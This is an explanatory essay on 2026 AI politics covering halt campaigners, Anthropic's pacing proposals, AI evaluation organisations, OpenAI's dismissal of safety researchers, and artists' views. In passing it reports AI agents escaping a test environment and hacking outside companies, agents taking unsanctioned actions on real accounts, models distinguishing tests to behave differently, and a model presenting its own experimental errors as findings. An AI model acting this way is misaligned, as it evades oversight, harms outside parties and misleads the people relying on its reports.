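Bowman concluded that humanity has two options. One is to stop all development toward AGI worldwide, which Bowman thought might be undesirable or impossible. The other is to succeed at three very difficult tasks: invent reliable alignment techniques, get every group that could build AGI to use them, and make sure that whoever controls the systems uses them for humanity's benefit. The second option is riskier than it may look because it requires all three. If each task had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance of succeeding at all three would be only about 51 percent.

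People can support a halt without being certain of doom. Tegmark compares a halt to the rule that companies may not sell a medicine until independent experts have approved it as safe. Someone could accept that rule for superintelligence and still think the first system would probably be harmless.

An OpenAI employee replied to Tegmark that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or what would count as working on it. The employee also expected a ban to push companies or countries into developing AI in secret. Tegmark answers the first objection by saying that legislators can work out definitions once there is political will for a ban. The second is harder to answer. PauseAI's plan to use the concentrated supply of advanced chips might help, since a secret project would still need them, but only if governments could track where the chips went.

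### The case for careful developers

Supporters of building assume that somebody will do it anyway. Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" in a passage that Lawfare quotes. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Justen lists three things that supporters think only a company at the frontier can do: do the research needed to align the most advanced systems, set standards that competitors feel pressure to match, and alert governments when something goes wrong across the field.

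In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this effect on competitors a "Race to the Top". He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

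Amodei concedes that although a company has more influence when it leads, leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, considers this a bad trade-off in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces competitors to copy both its safety practices and its race to superintelligence, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". The recruiting story may also be less impressive than it sounds, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, whatever attracted them.

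Amodei compares careful development mainly with careless development, while halt advocates compare it with a ban. The table uses invented numbers to show how this difference can lead two sincere people to opposite conclusions. Both think a ban has a 10 percent chance of happening if the careful company abstains and a 5 percent chance if it builds, and that a ban would leave a 2 percent risk of catastrophe.

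| Risk of catastrophe | Person who thinks care helps a lot | Person who thinks care helps little |
|---|---|---|
| No ban, careless companies lead | 30% | 90% |
| No ban, a careful company leads | 20% | 88% |
| Overall, if the careful company abstains | 27.2% | 81.2% |
| Overall, if the careful company builds | 19.1% | 83.7% |

The first person should want the company to build, and the second should want it to abstain. They agree about the politics, and both think careful companies are safer than careless ones, but they disagree about how much difference care makes.

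Some people reject Tegmark's two camps for a similar reason. One reader replied that people should seek global coordination but also prepare for it to fail, and that a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. A member of PauseAI wanted to cooperate with Anthropic employees who might sign the 2025 statement without joining either camp. Others thought asking people which side they were on would make them defensive and harder to persuade. Tegmark's supporters replied that the two policies are incompatible and that hiding the conflict would not help.

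### Anthropic as a dividing line

Seven senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Anthropic's ties to Open Philanthropy included a large 2021 investment by the foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Justen, the couple reportedly moved this stake, by then worth more than $500 million, into a separate nonprofit in early 2025. For about four years, then, the largest funder of AI safety work had a financial interest in one of the companies that the work concerned.

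Critics close to Yudkowsky call Anthropic hypocritical for advancing a technology that it describes as potentially catastrophic. The reply is that Anthropic is acting on its stated belief that careful developers reduce the risk, which is not hypocritical even if the belief is wrong. The charge is stronger when it concerns particular decisions. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

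The company's commercial success also makes the question harder. Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot easily test this promise because it depends on what the company's leaders believe, and they now have an enormous financial incentive to believe that safe development is possible. Justen notes that several employees have written openly about whether it is right to work at a frontier AI company while fearing what AI may do.

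### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In an essay that month, Amodei also asked for mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

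A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The letter asks the US government to help create tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The Decoder emphasizes that it calls only for the ability to slow development if necessary, not for a stop or a pause. The letter argues that companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that their systems' capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Economists call this a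 prisoner's dilemma. All the laboratories might prefer a slower race, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

Amodei signed the letter, and OpenAI endorsed its aim. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to a need to pace AI "at some point in the future". In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this point had arrived. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

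Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) also lists Hassabis as a supporter.

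Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 letter made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reason to think technical researchers could make better use of extra time now, but a weaker reason to have delayed the political work, since treaties and inspection systems can take years to set up.

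Politicians in Washington were reluctant to act. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the companies' warnings had run into "political intransigence". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

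On November 30, Amodei published the second part of his essay, which outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, allow outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The legislation would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, and create a broader system for pacing development. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible.

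The table compares four of these documents.

| Document | Main request | Position of laboratory heads |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | No head of a leading US company signed when Tegmark asked |
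| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Build the tools for a slowdown | Amodei signed |
| Amodei's proposals, November 2026 | Pass laws that slow development without stopping it | Amodei wrote them |

Tegmark found that people who want to race safely tend to prefer voluntary commitments to binding rules. Amodei is an exception on this point. He wants to keep building, but he also wants binding rules that leave states free to pass stricter laws and keep companies liable when their negligence causes harm.

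### Replies from both directions

*AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, answered Amodei's September essay with "go ahead, you guys are the frontier". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this reply as exposing the companies as insincere. Sacks is right that no law prevents a company from slowing down, but the letter and the essay both argue that one company's restraint would achieve little if its competitors carried on. Amodei adds that some forms of cooperation between companies are legally difficult without government support.

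In October, Sacks objected to a safety bill circulating in Congress that he called "Anthropic-written". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) explains that the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The concern is reasonable, because a fixed threshold becomes cheaper to reach as computers improve. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run of that size would cost about 3 percent as much after a decade. But legislators could fix this by raising the threshold over time.

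Sacks then dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. That may be partly true, but a company that only wanted protection would have little reason to support stricter state laws or to keep its own liability. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) shares Sacks' suspicion of the companies but wants the opposite policy. Noah called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, and also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

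Halt advocates kept protesting in San Francisco and London after Amodei's September call. They also tried to reach a wider public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the British nonprofit ControlAI was working with popular YouTube creators. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, compared with just over 8,000 for all videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026.

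Mowshowitz, a commentator who does not represent any halt group, gave the November essay a mixed review. He agreed with Amodei about liability and state laws, but thought Amodei had asserted, without really arguing, that good practices and moderate caution could make the risks very small. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

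Halt advocates also disagree among themselves. People replying to Tegmark distinguish those who never want superintelligence from those who would allow it once it was safe. The campaign groups ControlAI, PauseAI and Stop AI all want a moratorium now but disagree about what should follow. Before interviewing the pause campaigner Holly Elmore, Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, complained that people who fear advanced AI cannot seem to support the same causes, according to the transcript.

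### What "doomer" still means

Amodei dislikes the label "doomer", which his critics and AFP's guide have applied to him too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) defines "doomerism" as believing that doom is inevitable or, more generally, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

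"Doomer" can mean someone who considers an AI catastrophe plausible. In that sense it covers all three laboratory heads who signed the 2023 statement, so it doesn't distinguish people who want to halt AI from people who build it. A narrower definition, someone who thinks that catastrophe is inevitable, excludes most of the people usually called doomers. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but they campaign for a halt because they think people can still choose not to build it.

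The word still works as an insult, and sometimes as a rough description of how alarmed someone sounds. A better way to learn what policy a person supports is to ask what they think should happen while the evidence about safety is uncertain. Amodei would keep building, more slowly, unless he became convinced that nobody could do it safely. The signatories of the 2025 statement want companies to wait until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

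## Evaluation researchers and the groups that rely on their results

Evaluation researchers collect evidence about what AI systems can do and how they behave. Both halt advocates and supporters of careful development need this evidence. The researchers form a community because they share methods, employers and technical disputes, but they can run the same tests while disagreeing about extinction risk, regulation and whether to build more powerful systems.

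### What an evaluation is

An evaluation combines a set of tasks, a setup that gives the model tools and a budget, a scoring rule, and a standard of comparison. A well-known example is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes at a 50 percent success rate.

To get such a number, METR first records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

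P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes would succeed at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take people up to about 73 minutes. Both figures describe the same curve, so someone could quote the longer one to alarm an audience or the shorter one to reassure it.

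The horizon also measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI can work unattended. Readers have misunderstood these and other points often enough that METR's Thomas Kwa published a clarification in the organization's *Notes* in January 2026.

Several kinds of organization do this work.

| Who tests | Type of organization | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Can models complete long tasks, speed up AI research or escape human control? |
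| Apollo Research | Independent research organization | Do models deceive the people who use or build them? |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | How fast are AI's abilities and computing power growing? |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Could a model endanger the public or national security? |
| Laboratory teams | Part of an AI company | Does a new model meet the company's own conditions for release? |
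| Academics | Universities | Do the tests measure what people think they measure? |

Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, sort evaluation by its goals, methods and research culture, and find six main paradigms. Benchmarking compares systems on standard tests. "Evals", in their narrower use of the word, look for dangerous abilities and behavior. Construct-oriented work tries to infer underlying abilities, much as psychologists do with people. Exploratory work looks for unexpected behavior, and real-world impact studies examine what happens when people use a system. The sixth paradigm, which comes from engineering, is test, evaluation, verification and validation, and it checks whether a system meets its specification.

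Burden and colleagues argue that these paradigms often developed in isolation, use conflicting terms and overlook one another's work. A benchmark researcher may therefore report that a model is excellent at programming while an impact researcher reports that it barely helps programmers, even though neither has made a mistake.

The isolation seems less severe inside the larger organizations. METR, for example, builds task sets and also runs experiments on people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same piece of training software run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with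 a single task, so it is weak evidence about research in general, but it measured how much faster people worked with the newer model, which a benchmark of a model working alone cannot show.

### Auditors who do similar work

AI ethics researchers were testing commercial AI systems for harm before most of these organizations existed, usually calling the work "algorithm auditing". In 2018, "Gender Shades", by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No product misclassified more than 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, all three companies had released versions with smaller gaps between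 groups.

Auditors assemble a test set, run the system, score it and compare groups, which would be a familiar procedure to anyone at METR. They differ from METR and Apollo mainly in what they look for and how they get access. Auditors usually study a product already in use and the people it treats badly, while METR and Apollo mostly study dangers that newer models might bring. Auditors can also often work without the company's permission, because they need only the product that customers use.

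Every press guide that classifies Gebru puts her with the critics of present-day harms. "Gender Shades" also makes her an early evaluation researcher by occupation. A map based on occupation would therefore put her close to people whose fears about superintelligence she considers a distraction.

### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Epoch AI offers another example of how little the job determines a person's politics. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, left with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett to start Mechanize, whose stated goal was "the full automation of the economy". The company planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data. In its launch announcement, it described the roughly $60 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year as the potential market.

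Some people in AI safety were angry because they had valued Epoch as a neutral source of information about AI progress, and its former staff were now trying to speed that progress up. Their disappointment is understandable, but the founders could use the skills they already had. A task with an automatic grader can measure an AI system, and developers can also use it to train one by rewarding each success. A well-made evaluation is therefore useful both to people who want to monitor AI development and to people who want to accelerate it.

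Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, argued in a widely read 2022 essay that without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI would probably end in an AI takeover. METR doesn't try to make its staff agree, and it publishes rough research notes with a warning that they may not reflect the organization's views.

Many of METR's published results are also hard to assign to a side. In March 2026, its researchers reported that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. In July, METR's Kwa argued that coding agents had plausibly more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic. A skeptic could quote the March note, and someone who expects an imminent takeoff could quote the July one.

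### Two findings from November 2026

In November 2026, Epoch and METR published results that seemed to conflict. Epoch had collected tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded AI systems on them by the standard it applies to people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

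In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain why a model that scores below 100 percent on a task has still failed to do it acceptably without human help. In the October round of the test, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment but gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An employee would have had to find the mistake before anyone could use the report.

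METR's finding concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI had published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to each piece of text that actually comes next, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this number fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and at a rate of about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and has risen at about 17 percent a year since.

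The results are compatible because a model can improve quickly and still fall short of an employee. Epoch measured how far models are from a fixed human standard, and METR measured how fast they are improving at something else.

Each finding also has a weakness. Epoch's headline partly reflects its method, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could do it. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models pass, it will keep finding that models fail the remaining ones. The scores are more informative than the headline. The best average rose from 65 percent in October to 82 percent three weeks later, which would be rapid progress if the two rounds are comparable. METR's estimate depends on a few models released since February and on a sample of code, so it may overstate progress on other kinds of text.

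### Who used the findings, and for what

Hong and colleagues used Epoch's October results to explain why AI's effect on the economy has lagged behind its benchmark scores, and they expect that effect to grow as models cross the threshold on more tasks. A reader commenting as Foundation's Edge was more pessimistic about AI's readiness for work, citing the Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent had completed only 2.5 percent of real freelance projects to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety, which helps run that index, later reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, about six times the earlier rate, though it still failed on 84 percent of projects.

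In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) objected to METR's chart, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If gw is right, the sharp fall in log-perplexity in early 2026 shows a company catching up, not AI starting to speed up its own development. gw said METR should have treated this as the default explanation, but did not claim to have proved it. That seems fair, and the explanation can be tested. Gains from catching up should run out, so gw's explanation will look much weaker if log-perplexity keeps falling as fast through 2027.

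Others used OpenAI's data to argue about regulation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on log-perplexity. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own curve. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that log-perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

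*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) uses the same gap to argue against relying on one number. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to put more effort into later training.

METR researchers have tried to explain why the loss data show a sudden break when broader capability indices do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they hypothesized in a December 5 note that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

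An earlier METR report, published on November 5, prompted a similar argument. It assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took it as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Davidson describes a loop in which better models do more research, which produces better models.

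The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used Epoch's index to dispute this reading in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length, and at Anthropic in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a further speed-up, nostalgebraist argued, the whole industry should have accelerated twice, but it did not. Anthropic may simply have adopted OpenAI's method later.

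Epoch AI has published evidence for doubting an acceleration, but like METR it has also found one, dating from about the arrival of reasoning models, on most of the measures it examined. One index, built from a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd weighed Epoch's index with other evidence in May 2026 and concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed up overall progress much. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, then announced a record index score of 174 for Fable 5.2. Less than a week later, Epoch reported that the same model could not do the work of Epoch's employees. Quoting only one of these announcements would give a misleading impression of what Epoch thinks.

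### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, a public dispute arose over contact between a laboratory's staff and an outside evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on October 2 that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

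On October 8, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups giving their account. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

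OpenAI responded the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a thorough investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It did not say what the three had done.

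Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Both accounts fit a disagreement about what staff may tell an evaluator, and neither identifies the information involved. Even if the researchers broke a valid OpenAI policy, their dismissals could make other employees more reluctant to talk to METR. The most useful evidence would be the policy and a description of what the researchers shared.

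The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI broke up its preparedness team in August, after dissolving two other safety teams. This shows that evaluators inside a company depend on its management. Some readers will connect the breakup with the later dismissals, but it doesn't explain why these three people lost their jobs.

The dispute does not fit a map that separates the companies from their critics. A year earlier, Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. Both kept doing safety research after moving to OpenAI, but the company could decide whom they were allowed to tell about it.

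### Access, money and the charge of providing cover

Outside evaluators need companies to give them access to models, often before release, and sometimes to internal documents. METR (2025) assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it and reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. This access lets METR examine things that an auditor with a customer account could not, but it comes with conditions.

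METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing its open model, gpt-oss, and disclosed that the company had checked the review before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft, because it considers such drafts confidential. METR removed the passage and said that its conclusions had not changed. The edit was small, but the comparison would have helped readers see how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice.

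Confidentiality also makes it harder for others to check the results. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress with different trend lines, and the data seemed to fit a single large jump followed by moderate acceleration. METR had rejected the idea that a jump alone explained the pattern, but dprkay complained that METR "weren't allowed to share almost any of the relevant data". Readers therefore had to take part of METR's argument on trust.

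Funding from AI companies can also make evaluation results harder to trust. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has received free access and computing credits. Epoch did accept OpenAI's money for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but did not make the funding public until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, or that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. The funding gave people a reason to doubt the score, though it did not prove that the score was wrong.

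Critics complain more broadly that evaluations help companies appear responsible while they continue to build dangerous systems. OpenAI says outside assessments strengthen rigor, guard against confirmation bias and inform its decisions about releasing models. To advocates of halting AI development, this can sound like an approval process in which the applicant chooses the inspector. Ethics researchers have a similar worry, which they call "audit-washing".

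OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident partly supports the complaint. When Representative Greg Casar asked about the incident, the company pointed to assessments by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested. OpenAI could cite METR's work in place of the original records, although that work did not cause the refusal to release them.

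Passing a test can also mean less than the public assumes. METR's researchers reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from ability tests. A model that behaves well when it recognizes a test might behave differently elsewhere.

Evaluators generally reply that they do not certify models as safe. METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before their public release, so testing just before a launch is not enough. Evaluators also publish results that embarrass the companies they work with. The UK AI Security Institute revealed in August 2026 that agents using an OpenAI model had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts during its tests, and the security company Irregular found a separate incident, according to Casar's first letter. The public might never have learned of either without evaluators.

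This is a good defense of testing, but it does not answer the complaint about who controls access. As long as access is voluntary, a company can stop cooperating with an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, and the evaluator knows this when deciding what to publish. Amodei's proposal to require evaluators inside laboratories would reduce that pressure, as would a government inquiry. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of policy, safety and research leaders asked for a federal investigation of the Hugging Face breach with help from independent auditors.

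## Artists: consent, pay, refusal and AI as a tool

Artists, like evaluation researchers, share an occupation but not a position on AI. *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (Lovato, Zimmerman and Karson, 2025) describes tensions among artists and between artists and the companies that make the models. Most of the positions artists take fall into four groups.

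| Stance | What it involves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a medium | Making art with models, or about how they work | Anna Ridler, Terence Broad, Mario Klingemann |
| Refusal | Declining to use generative AI | Guillermo del Toro, the drawing app Procreate |
| Consent and payment | Asking developers to get permission, disclose their training data or pay | Karla Ortiz, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA |
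| Wider AI risk | Supporting rules against disasters that have nothing to do with the arts | Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Jane Fonda, SAG-AFTRA |

The film director Guillermo del Toro told NPR in 2025 that he had answered a question about his stance on AI with "I'd rather die." The chief executive of Procreate, a drawing app, promised in 2024 to keep generative AI out of it.

Many people hold more than one of these views. In 2021, the musician Holly Herndon released a model of her voice that other people could sing through. She then co-founded a company whose search tool lets artists find their work in popular training sets and ask developers to leave it out. The actor Natasha Lyonne co-founded a film studio that uses a model trained on licensed footage. In December 2025, she and Gordon-Levitt helped launch the Creators Coalition on AI, which wants consent and payment for creative work but does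 not reject the technology.

### Artists who work with models

Some artists were using machine learning years before image generators became consumer products. For *Myriad (Tulips)* (2018), Anna Ridler compiled a large set of tulip photographs by hand and exhibited them beside a video generated by a model trained on them. Because Ridler supplied the training data, the work avoids the dispute over consent. In *Ghosts*, Terence Broad altered the image generator Stable Diffusion to stop it from producing human bodies, and found that it still produced traces of supermodels such as Kate Moss.

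Sanchez, Dzhimova and colleagues (2026), in *Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution*, interviewed Broad and 29 other artists who had made work involving machine learning before 2020. The artists disagreed about who is responsible for the ethics of large models. In four of the 29 interviews (one was with a duo), artists said that nobody can build such models ethically, because collecting enough data means taking it. One wondered whether using such a model for even a small part of a piece would leave all of it "tainted". In three interviews, artists held users responsible for what they make. In three others, artists valued creative freedom more than these ethical concerns, and one of them called copyright an "old-fashioned concept".

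Several artists said that the boom in generative AI had made their working lives harder. A poet who writes with computer programs has to explain that this doesn't mean typing a request into ChatGPT. An artist who has worked in editorial illustration said some people now refuse to work with anyone who uses AI. Two artists were thinking of giving up machine learning, one because it seemed to do "more harm than good". The sample overrepresents English speakers who appear in online galleries, but it shows that an artist can move from using AI to refusing it.

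In September 2023, a group of artists who use generative AI sent the US Congress a letter, published by Creative Commons as *Artists Using Generative AI Demand Seat at Table from US Congress* (2023). They objected to the idea that their work consists of typing prompts or stealing, and said that AI tools make art accessible to people who are disabled or who lack money or connections. Creative Commons, a licensing nonprofit that supported the letter, reported that such artists had faced harassment and death threats. The signatories acknowledged that corporations often use technology to exploit artists' labor.

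Klingemann and the artist Nettrice Gaskins signed. So did two founders of Runway, an AI company that other artists are suing, but most of the nearly 200 signatories were individual artists.

The artist Tim Boucher, who signed the letter, says the advocacy group Fight for the Future helped produce it. The group also supported a day of action that autumn against letting corporations copyright AI-generated art. Its spokesperson said in Hyperallergic's *Artists Call on Congress to Stop Corporations From Copyrighting AI Art* that copyright should encourage human creativity, not help large companies employ fewer artists. These positions are compatible, since an artist may want to use a generator but not want a film studio to replace them with one.

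### What surveys of artists show

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Ninety-nine percent disliked generative AI, 92 percent strongly, and 85 percent never used it in their work. Most said it had reduced their income and made their jobs or client base less secure.

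Even in this group, some people used generative AI although they disliked it. If 15 percent used it at least occasionally and only 1 percent did not dislike it, the overlap must be at least about 14 percent. Some said a client or employer had pressed them to use it. A former boss had told one participant that employees who wanted a future at the company had to "embrace Ai". Other artists felt pressure to avoid it. An illustrator called being caught with AI art "a death sentence" in any serious field, and another artist now records the process of making most pieces to prove that no AI was involved.

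The survey probably overstates hostility among artists in general. Harry Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited most participants through online communities, starting from a personal network. Presenting the survey as a study of workplace impacts may also have attracted people with complaints. Jiang and colleagues say they do not claim to represent all professional visual artists. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) nevertheless uses the same percentages as evidence of "a massive rejection of the technology as a whole by the artistic community".

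Answers from about 252 artists in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) are much more mixed. They appear to come from the survey that Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues reported earlier in *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models are a threat to art workers | 60.6% | 17.5% | 21.9% |
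| AI art models are a positive development in art | 46.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Model creators should have to disclose in detail what they train on | 81.0% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| AI-generated work in an artist's style should belong to that artist | 43.7% | 20.2% | 36.1% |

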